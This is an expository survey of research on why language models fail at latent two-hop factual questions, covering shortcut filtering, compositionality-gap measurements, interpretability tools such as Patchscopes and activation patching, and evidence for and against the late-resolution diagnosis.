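# Two-hop reasoning failures inside language models: the late-resolution diagnosis and back-patching repairs

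## What is a latent two-hop question, and how is it studied inside a model?

A two-hop question asks for a fact that one normally reaches by way of another fact. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has the completion "Yoko Ono", and the natural route to it runs through John Lennon, whom the prompt never names. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use this prompt as their running example and write it as two triples:

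(Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The two triples have the general form (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). Each triple is one hop, a factual lookup that starts from an entity and a relation and ends at another entity. The source entity e1 is "Imagine", the bridge entity e2 is John Lennon, and the answer entity e3 is Yoko Ono. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) treats relations as functions, so the whole question is r2(r1(e1)), and the second lookup cannot start until the first has returned e2.

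When asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a language model can respond in two ways. It can write out the intermediate step, as in "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono", which is called a chain of thought. Or it can use latent reasoning, giving "Yoko Ono" as its very next words, in which case any lookup of Lennon has to happen in the model's internal computation. The two can work together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) remarks that a model able to take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply as a model that takes one, with a chain of the same length.

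A correct answer does not show that the model made two hops. Yoko Ono's name appears in a lot of text about Imagine, so a model may have learned to associate the two. Reaching the right answer without the bridge entity is called a shortcut. To screen for shortcuts, Biran and colleagues ran each question twice more, each time with a different part removed. They dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", which would suggest a guess at someone famous, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which would suggest a direct link from source to answer. Between about 70,000 and 74,000 of the 82,020 questions remained, depending on the model. Some shortcuts can still pass both filters. A model might have stored "spouse of the performer of Imagine" as if it were a single relation, and removing either part would disrupt that memory just as it would disrupt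 two real lookups, so distinguishing the two requires looking inside the model.

### What a single forward pass can do

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each one a position, and turns each into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in a fixed order. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and each layer changes it by addition:

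new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from earlier positions only. The MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from the first layer to the last.

Attention helps recall facts, although the usual short account is that attention moves information and MLPs do the recalling. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces the process for one-hop prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLPs add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the representation of the name's last token. Information about the relation, "owned by", then moves to the end of the prompt, and attention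 heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from that representation. Attention's share of the recall seems to be larger still in models of the Qwen family, for which *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last token of the subject.

Within one forward pass, a hidden state at layer 12 depends only on hidden states at layer 11, in its own position and earlier ones. Information can therefore move to later layers and later positions, but not back to earlier layers. If a lookup finishes in layer 20 of a 32-layer model, only 12 layers remain for the steps that follow, however long the prompt is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by counting the longest chain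 of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. For a standard transformer, the count grows with the number of layers but only logarithmically with prompt length. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations for a prompt of T tokens, so doubling the prompt adds 20 operations. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that a closely related measure has risen slowly across open-weight models in recent years. They expect large jumps only from architectures that feed hidden states back into the model.

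A standard transformer can get around the limit only by writing tokens. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass as ordinary input at the first layer. The second hop can then use every layer, as it would in the one-hop prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a general theorem behind this. Without written steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by very shallow circuits. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. Fan and Xiao (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that the content of these steps matters, because replacing them with filler tokens on a serial task lowers accuracy to the limit for shallow computation.

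A latent two-hop question is still possible to answer, since two lookups in a row are a small task for a model with 32 layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that answers k-hop questions in one forward pass with k layers, though in one version every layer has to hold a complete table of the facts. With a chain of thought, a single layer is enough. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy on new two-, three- and four-hop questions, given enough training examples. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops. Depth becomes an obstacle to two hops when the first lookup ends late, or when the remaining layers cannot perform the second.

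Two positions in the prompt matter most for finding where the lookups happen. The first, t1, is the last token of the first hop, here the end of "Imagine". Because attention only reaches backwards, t1 is the earliest position where the model has access to all of "the performer of Imagine" and could identify Lennon from the prompt. The second, t2, is the last token of the whole prompt, "is", from which the model produces its answer. Since "spouse" comes before "Imagine", the architecture allows the model to do both lookups at t1 and pass the answer on to t2, so experiments are needed to determine where each lookup occurs. Later studies such as *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examine the same two positions.

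### Four tools

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one. The researcher takes the state at t1 after, say, layer 15, applies the model's output step to it, and checks how much probability goes to "John". Yang and colleagues measured bridge recall this way, using the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. The method needs no training and very little compute. However, it can only return single tokens, so it can't distinguish between the many names that begin with "John". It also works poorly in early layers, where a hidden state may carry information in a form that the output step cannot decode.

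Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), has the model describe a hidden state in words. The researcher records the state at t1 and starts a second run on an unrelated target prompt. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that pairs three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a bare "x". At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one and lets the model continue. If the model then describes John Lennon, the bridge entity was decodable from that state. The method works on early layers that the logit lens misses. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, the first two layers yielded a country in the United Kingdom, the fourth a royal title, and the sixth Diana herself. They also point out that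 the layers after the patch can add information. Given a state that encoded only the song, the model could look up the singer during the second run and write "a song by John Lennon". Biran and colleagues also scored generously. They tried every target layer, sampled three continuations for each, and counted a success if any continuation described the bridge entity.

Attention knockout stops t2 from attending to t1 by setting the corresponding attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Biran and colleagues did this for seven neighbouring layers at a time. If the model no longer answers "Yoko Ono", then information necessary for that answer was passing from "Imagine" to "is" in those layers. The test doesn't show whether that information was the song, the performer or the finished answer. When the model already gets a question wrong, knockout can't remove a correct answer,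 so the researchers counted any change in the generated text, which is a weaker signal.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state during one run with a state recorded in another. For example, one could run "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", for which the answer is Jay-Z, and insert at t1 the state recorded from the Imagine prompt at the same layer. A shift towards "Yoko Ono" would show that this state was sufficient to bring the Lennon answer into the Halo run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes this test of sufficiency from the reverse test of necessity, which inserts a state from the Halo run into the Imagine run. The two tests can disagree. If the answer depends on two components together, restoring one has no effect, while corrupting either does damage. If one component can substitute for the other, restoring either is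 enough, while corrupting only one has no effect. Both tests detect only what differs between the two prompts, so they miss components that handle any question about a spouse. Back-patching, the repair that Biran and colleagues propose, is a variant that copies a later layer's state into an earlier layer of the same prompt.

### Decodable is not the same as used

The logit lens and Patchscopes can show that a hidden state contains the bridge entity in readable form, but not that the rest of the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) classes logit lens results as evidence about representation, not about causes.

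A model may not use a quantity that can be read from its hidden states. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's position. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The textbook method first divides N by B to the power D, and a linear readout recovered that quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96) from the hidden states at the token for D. Darade and Thorat then replaced everything the output positions read from that token with material from other prompts. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions used D from that token but did not use the quotient. The quotient may have been readable partly because such quantities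 are easy to read out of a network whatever it has learned, since the same readouts already worked fairly well before training.

Likewise, if Patchscopes decodes Lennon from t1 at layer 9, the model may use that information to look up his spouse, or it may reach Yoko Ono by a shortcut that doesn't use it. A failed decoding does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode. Knockout and patching give better evidence that the model uses the information, but they usually change one place at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that the effect of one component, measured alone, can change once another component upstream has changed. The size of this change varies. In a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2, the median change in the effect they tested was only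 2.62% of its typical size.

Yang and colleagues tested recall and use separately on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. To test recall, they compared prompts that describe the bridge entity with near-copies that describe someone else, and checked whether the bridge's logit-lens score was higher for the first. It was higher in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test use, they altered the hidden state to raise that score and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for the one-hop prompt that names the bridge. It did in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. This rate varied widely by question type, and exceeded 80% for up to 23% of the types.

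## How often do models fail when they know both facts?

A model that has never learned who performed "Imagine" will miss the question about the performer's spouse for an uninteresting reason. The failure that needs explaining is narrower. The model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", and still gets the combined question wrong. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, found this failure consistently, and called its rate the compositionality gap:

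gap = (questions with both single facts right but the combination wrong) / (questions with both single facts right)

If a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and answers 600 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Questions where the model lacks either fact are left out of both counts, so missing knowledge alone does not raise the gap.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often newer models fail on combinations whose parts they can answer, using four tasks with 100 examples each. Two tasks are factual, going from a book to its author's birth year and from a park to the capital of its country. The other two are finding the Spanish for an English word's antonym, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The average failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in Meta's Llama 3 family,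 and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in the open OLMo 2 family. Each increase in size reduced the rate by less than the one before, and there was no improvement between the 70-billion Llama and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. These averages depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. Across a wider set of 18, the 3-billion Llama's failure rate ranged from 20% to 100%.

Written reasoning narrowed the gap, though unevenly. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes a chain of thought before answering, had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, which does not. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its non-reasoning model V3.

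The formula uses a lenient test of knowledge, counting a fact as known after one correct answer. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked for each fact in several wordings and kept a question only if the model answered every wording correctly and consistently. This stricter test removed 15–44% of the cases that pass the usual one and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge of the individual facts therefore explains some apparent failures to combine them, but not enough to account for gaps of 40% or more.

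The study's other numbers apply less well to two-hop questions. In its shortest items, the model has to put two events in order, such as the invention of the telephone and the first flight, and it doesn't need either date to look up the other. On these items, three models with nearly equal factual stability (88–90%) failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. The samples were tiny, at 17 to 25 questions each, but the spread suggests that training after pretraining affects a model's ability to combine facts, even when it hardly changes which facts the model knows.

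### Removing the shortcuts

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, while shaky knowledge makes it look larger. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of shortcuts with a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to identify the year as 1984 and then recall the host, but it may have linked Johansson's name directly to "United States", or may guess "United States" because those words often follow "the country of".

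Biran and colleagues' filters, which drop a question if the model can answer a shortened form of it, catch many such guesses. Yang and colleagues kept a version of that test and added a search of the training text. They first checked the questions that Press and colleagues had used against Dolma, a large public training corpus. For 85% of them, the source and the answer occurred together in at least one document. The share was 100% when the answer was the capital of a celebrity's country, but about 21% when it was the country's name in Urdu. A single shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link, so the 85% is better read as the share of questions at risk of being answered by shortcut than as the share that were.

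They then built a new dataset, SOCRATES, to keep that risk low. They used the public database Wikidata to find pairs of facts that are each well known but that people seldom mention together. They left out questions whose bridge entity is obvious from the source's name (the University of Washington is plainly in the United States) and questions whose source and answer are directly connected in some other way, which left roughly 100,000 candidates. Next they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and discarded every candidate whose source and answer, under any of their known names, appeared in the same document. This reduced the set to 7,232 questions.

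During testing they also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates. Their score, latent composability, is the share of the remaining known-fact questions that the model gets right, so it equals one minus the gap after these exclusions. When comparing models, they used only questions whose single facts every model knew, because a model that knows more facts would otherwise be tested on a different set of questions.

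Forty-one models took the test. The two best did very well or very badly, depending on the bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All four types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low because 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. Both models would have scored near 45% on a dataset with equal numbers of country and year questions, so neither 8% nor 45% is a general rate at which these models combine facts. The country scores are based on at most 166 questions, and fewer after excluding those with unknown facts or lucky guesses. Still, the strong results persisted when Yang and colleagues extended their search for shared pages to the whole web through Google.

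With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score over the whole dataset rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and its scores for different bridge types came much closer together. There were almost no questions that a model could answer latently but not with one. The models therefore had the facts and could combine them, as long as they could write down the year first.

Model size made less difference than the bridge entity did. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. On a comparison dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts, the models scored about three times as high. Without that protection, researchers can easily mistake better memorisation for better reasoning.

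The reason countries are so much easier than years is uncertain. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. They also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and recovered the bridge entity more often when it was a country, so the first hop may be failing on year questions.

A small result from the open model OLMo 7B suggests that shortcuts don't explain all the successes. The model's training data is public and in a known order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the source and answer of these questions never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions whose single facts the model knew at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. The success rate is low and the model is small, but one would expect this order if the model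 were combining the two facts.

### Facts that nobody could have memorised

No filter can be complete when a model's training data is secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by making up 693 triples about fictional characters, such as Russ, whose spouse is Hay, who comes from a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four finished models, training them a little further on these facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact and not just one sentence about it. For 450 of the triples, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models what to do. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test.

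The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but without one, all four scored at chance. Accuracy can miss partial learning, since a model may learn to give the right city more probability without ranking it first. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to the right answer, and it was about the same as for a random answer from other test questions. They first released this work as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and that title fits this experiment better than the later ones.

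One of two attempts to help Llama addressed the order in which it stores facts. A model can use the second fact only after the first, so it might fail if the second is stored in earlier layers. The researchers trained the first-hop facts into layers 0–12 and the second-hop facts into layers 12–24, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. The model still failed to combine the facts. This was not a clean test, because staged training also weakened the model's recall of single facts. But a simpler argument also suggests that storage order isn't the whole explanation. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be near 50% rather than at chance.

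The other attempt gave Llama an extra training signal for producing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the last token of the words that describe it. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the bridge entity reliably appeared there.

Llama did combine two invented facts when they appeared in the same training document, and also when Balesni and colleagues put them in the prompt among ten unrelated triples. The same-document result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, training can take a shortcut and link Russ directly to Showing if both occur in one document.

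Their last experiment avoids this weakness. They taught Llama only an invented first fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for something about Scala that the model had learned in pretraining, such as its creator. No document connects Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Across 63 types of question, Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the facts from pretraining about 65% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two, which is roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts.

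Models can therefore do latent two-hop reasoning, even though they failed completely when both facts were invented. The invented fact always came first in this experiment, so the results show that a model can get a bridge entity from a fact it learned by fine-tuning. They do not show whether it can also look up such a fact second, from a bridge entity that exists only inside the model.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

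When both facts are in the prompt, the model has little to retrieve but must still combine them. *Physics of Language Models*, which mainly compares architectures, includes a test of this kind. The seven-sentence test gives the birth years of three people, pairs each with a new person born in the same year, and ends with a question about when one of the new people was born. With three years to choose from, guessing scores 33.3%.

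*Physics of Language Models* reports results for models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens. Nearly all stayed within five percentage points of the guessing rate. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. These transformers still found a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time with that much unrelated text, so the difficulty came from the extra hop. Including three worked examples in the prompt made no noticeable difference, and neither did asking about things other than birth years.

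These were base models. Much larger models with further training find the task easy when the facts are in the prompt, but they still often fail when they have to rely on memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on chains of Wikidata facts, with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all the models correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop ones. From memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions, a compositionality gap of 36–63%, although the researchers had checked that the models knew every fact.

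The contrast suggests that memory is the difficult part, at least for two hops in large models, but combining facts given in a prompt can also be hard. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain, because the model must also check that no direct connection exists. Smaller models can struggle even with family relations. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B all the facts for a set of kinship, spatial and numerical puzzles. It failed 89% of the puzzles whose sub-questions it had answered correctly, though only 36 puzzles met that condition.

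Accuracy falls quickly when models answer longer chains from memory. In Detkov and colleagues' comparison, no model exceeded 12% on chains of four or more hops. The best two-hop result was 64%. If each join between two facts succeeded independently at that rate, a four-hop chain, which has three joins, would succeed about 26% of the time. The actual rate is less than half that, as one would expect if the early hops used up something that the later ones need, such as layers.

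Even the two-hop figures may somewhat overstate how well models reason. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with a direct Wikidata link between non-adjacent entities, but they did not search training text as Yang and colleagues did. The rise from GPT-4o's 7.6% to 64% also does not measure two years of progress, because the newer test has a different mix of relations and is not dominated by birth years.

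### How far scale has closed the gap

Proprietary models provide better evidence of progress. Some of it comes from questions that go through numbers, similar to the year questions that GPT-4o failed. An example is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Other questions use the number to identify a Nobel laureate or a US state. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. When asked to answer immediately, GPT-4 gets 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gets 31% with two hops and 7% with three, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 60% and 34% respectively. All of them are at or near chance with four hops.

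The Claude and Gemini scores come from prompts padded with filler tokens, which raise the scores considerably. They are also plain accuracies, so some wrong answers come from not knowing a fact rather than failing to combine two known ones. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so there is a small chance that it wrote hidden reasoning steps on some questions. The trend also isn't smooth, since Claude Opus 4.5 does worse than Opus 4.

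OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can follow longer chains. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts without writing any reasoning, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30%. When the question describes Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, which adds another hop, Astra's accuracy falls to 70% and Sol's to zero. A few hand-written questions like these show that a model can follow such chains, but they don't measure how often it fails.

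Two-hop failure is now much less common in frontier models, but size alone is a poor predictor of it. Within the Llama 3 family, going from 70 to 405 billion parameters did not reduce it. The failure remains common in large open models that answer from memory, and it gets worse with every added hop. In the controlled experiments, models always failed to combine two facts they had learned separately through fine-tuning. Failure also depends on the bridge entity, which a simple shortage of layers cannot explain. GPT-4o succeeded on about 85% of questions that went through a country and 6% of those that went through a year, although both kinds needed two lookups and it had the same layers available for each. If depth is the problem, the first lookup must finish later for some bridge entities than for others, or produce a result that is harder for the remaining layers to use.

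## Is the first hop resolved too late?

Biran and colleagues proposed the late-resolution diagnosis. They assume that a model answers a two-hop question by running the same kind of fact lookup twice. If John Lennon, the bridge entity, emerges at a high layer, the layers above it may be unable to supply his spouse, even though the model can do so when the prompt names him. If the diagnosis is right, the bridge entity should appear at a higher layer on questions the model gets wrong than on questions it gets right, which one can check inside the model.

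### Two sets of questions for each model

Biran and colleagues built each question around a bridge entity, chosen from Wikidata entities with especially many recorded statements. They paired one fact that leads to the bridge with one that leads away from it, then used hand-written templates to turn the pairs into 82,020 questions. They applied their two shortcut filters separately for each of six models: Meta's LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion), and the open research models Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

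For each model, they drew two samples of questions. In the correct set, the model correctly answers both the two-hop question and the first hop alone. In the incorrect set, it answers each hop correctly on its own but gets the two-hop question wrong, which is the failure the compositionality gap measures. They took at most 100 questions per type of bridge entity for the correct set and 50 for the incorrect set. This left 172 to 656 questions per model in the correct set and 202 to 595 in the incorrect set. Because of the caps, these sizes don't show how often a model fails.

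The two sets contain different questions, which weakens any comparison between them. Suppose models identify a song's performer at a higher layer than a book's author, and song questions fail more often for some unrelated reason. The first hop would then tend to resolve later in the failed questions, even if late resolution didn't cause the failures. The criteria for the correct set are also slightly less strict. They don't require the model to know the second fact on its own, so the set may still include a few questions the model answered through shortcuts.

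### From "Imagine" to "is"

Biran and colleagues ran Patchscopes on every layer at t1 (the end of "Imagine") and t2 (the final "is"), and noted the first layer from which they could decode each entity. To find when information moves from t1 to t2, they used attention knockout, Patchscopes at t2, and a version of the logit lens applied separately to each attention or MLP update. They counted a movement if any of these tests detected it. The table follows the proposed pathway from left to right. Each cell gives the share of questions with a detection and the mean layer of the first detection.

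| Model (layers) | Outcome | Bridge at t1 | Information moves to t2 | Bridge at t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | Correct | 56%, 8.9 | 86%, 12.8 | 41%, 15.3 | 73%, 16.2 |
| | Incorrect | 41%, 9.1 | 95%, 8.1 | 36%, 16.4 | 47%, 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | Correct | 49%, 7.7 | 82%, 15.5 | 34%, 18.2 | 71%, 16.9 |
| | Incorrect | 48%, 7.4 | 71%, 17.0 | 37%, 17.9 | 33%, 16.9 |
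| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | Correct | 46%, 8.9 | 78%, 10.2 | 37%, 14.3 | 74%, 13.5 |
| | Incorrect | 46%, 11.9 | 83%, 7.5 | 25%, 15.3 | 40%, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | Correct | 63%, 27.1 | 90%, 29.1 | 46%, 35.2 | 86%, 30.7 |
| | Incorrect | 57%, 29.2 | 94%, 20.1 | 46%, 34.5 | 50%, 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Correct | 75%, 5.4 | 97%, 11.9 | 75%, 11.4 | 80%, 14.1 |
| | Incorrect | 78%, 4.9 | 95%, 8.1 | 67%, 9.2 | 65%, 13.6 |
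| Pythia 12B (36) | Correct | 73%, 5.0 | 94%, 11.2 | 66%, 12.2 | 77%, 13.5 |
| | Incorrect | 61%, 6.3 | 94%, 9.3 | 42%, 12.9 | 52%, 17.2 |

When LLaMA 3 8B answers correctly, the bridge entity becomes decodable at t1 around layer 9, information moves to t2 around layer 10, and the answer becomes decodable there between layers 13 and 14. The same order holds on average in all six models. This is good evidence that the models often do the two hops one after the other, at different positions and in different layers.

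The column for the bridge at t2 fits less well. In three of the LLaMA models, the bridge becomes decodable at "is" only after the answer does (layer 35.2 against 30.7 in the 70-billion model). We would expect the opposite order if information about Lennon had to reach that position before the model could look up his spouse there. The averages cover different sets of questions (in the 70-billion model, the bridge was decodable at t2 in 46% of correct cases and the answer in 86%), so this isn't a direct contradiction. But the model may sometimes do part of the second lookup at t1, or pass on information about Lennon in a form that Patchscopes doesn't decode as his name.

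The answer becomes decodable before it becomes the model's top candidate for output. Biran and colleagues projected the attention and MLP updates at t2 onto the vocabulary to find where the model's final output word first became the top candidate. On questions answered correctly, this happened in MLP updates more often than in attention updates in every model, for example 69% against 29% in LLaMA 2 13B. In that model it happened around layer 33 of 40, about 16 layers after the answer was first decodable.

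### Are the failures late?

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appears later in failures than in successes. The delay is 3.0 layers in LLaMA 3 8B, 2.1 in LLaMA 3 70B, 1.3 in Pythia 12B and 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appears slightly earlier in failures, by 0.3 and 0.5 layers. Differences of half a layer or less are too small to count for or against the diagnosis, which leaves three models with a noticeable delay.

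LLaMA 3 8B has the largest delay, but even its failures can't simply be due to running out of layers. In those failures, the bridge is decodable by about layer 12 of 32, and when the model succeeds, the answer appears at t2 fewer than five layers after the bridge appears at t1. "Too late" can therefore be right only if the second lookup depends on particular layers and the bridge appears after them.

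The averages also leave out every question for which the researchers never decoded the bridge. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge appears at almost the same layer in correct and incorrect cases, but it was decodable in 56% of correct cases and only 41% of incorrect ones, so the model's problem looks more like a missing bridge than a late one. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge was decodable in 46% of cases in both sets, and only the layer differs. The averages understate the delay if the bridge formed very late in the undecoded failures, but if it never formed, late resolution doesn't explain those failures. The bridge may also have formed without being decodable, since even when a model answered correctly, the researchers could decode that answer at t2 only 71–86% of the time.

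A weakly encoded bridge entity will also tend to be detected later than a clearly encoded one, even if both form at the same layer. Biran and colleagues' generous scoring allowed about 96 attempts to decode each state in a 32-layer model. If a state encodes Lennon clearly, at least one attempt will almost certainly produce his name, but if the encoding is weak, several layers may pass before an attempt happens to succeed. The three-layer delay in LLaMA 3 8B could therefore reflect later formation, weaker encoding or both.

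Information seems to leave t1 earlier in failures, in every model except LLaMA 2 13B. The difference reaches 4.7 layers in LLaMA 2 7B and 9 in LLaMA 3 70B. In the failures of LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, information leaves, on average, before the bridge is decodable. Taken at face value, these results mean that the final position reads from "Imagine" too soon and collects information about the song before the model has identified the performer. Biran and colleagues raise this possibility, and they summarize the failures as entities appearing later while information moves earlier.

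However, the knockout test was looser for failures, where any change in the generated text counted as a detection. On correct questions, the model had to lose the right answer. Cutting attention across seven layers could easily change the wording, or swap one wrong answer for another, without removing anything about Lennon. Because the table records the first layer where a test succeeds, a looser test will tend to give earlier layers and more detections. Detection rates are indeed higher for failures than for successes in LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models. The scoring could explain some or all of the difference, and applying the any-change test to the correct questions would show how much.

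The last column is better evidence of a delay, but it also limits how much a late first hop can explain. The answer appears later in failures in the same four models as the bridge, and its delay is larger in each. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the bridge appears 2.1 layers later and the answer 5.2 layers later, so some of the answer's delay must arise after the first hop. In 33–65% of failures, depending on the model, the correct answer was decodable at t2, but the model still produced something else. Some of these decoded answers may have come from the second run that Patchscopes uses. In the remaining cases, the model had completed both hops and then lost the answer.

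These measurements are suggestive, and Biran and colleagues conclude only that failures could be due to a late first hop. They rely more on back-patching, which in each model produced the right answer to between a third and two-thirds of the failed questions under at least one choice of layers.

### Model size and the second hop

If layers are what the second hop lacks, deeper models should do it better. Yang and colleagues, in their study of LLaMA 2, tested the two hops separately on 45,595 questions of 52 types. In the recall test, they compared each prompt with a version that had a different source entity or a different relation. In the test of use, they nudged a hidden state x in the direction that raises the bridge's logit-lens score R most steeply:

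x̂(α) = x + α ∇R(x)

They then checked whether a small increase in α from zero brings the two-hop output closer to the one-hop output, with closeness measured by cross-entropy averaged in both directions. Only the sign of the change counts. A tiny improvement scores the same as a large one, and the model doesn't have to get the question right, so the results are not success rates. The best result at any layer was:

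| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge recalled, source entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Bridge recalled, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Output moves towards the one-hop output | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Recall of the bridge entity improved with model size, but use of it did not. The number of question types on which each exceeded 80% shows the same pattern. With changed source entities, that number rose from 18 to 25 to 34 for recall and fell from 10 to 7 to 5 for use.

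This is a problem for a simple version of the diagnosis, because the largest model has 80 layers and the smallest has 32. Deeper models seem to spread their work over more layers. In the two LLaMA 3 models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge appears about 28% of the way up the smaller model and 34% of the way up the larger one. That still leaves 23 layers for the second hop in the smaller model and more than 50 in the larger. Extra layers evidently don't help unless they can do the second lookup.

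The two studies also disagree about where the first hop ends. In LLaMA 2 7B, Yang and colleagues' evidence for recall peaks at layer 31 when they change the source entity, and at layer 20 when they change the relation. Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge around layer 9 of the same model. Their map of successful decodings in LLaMA 2 13B suggests that the bridge is present early but takes on a form close to output much later. States from early layers yield the bridge when other layers can process them further, while states from late layers yield it almost only when inserted after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. Anyone relying on the logit lens alone would therefore greatly overestimate how late the first hop happens.

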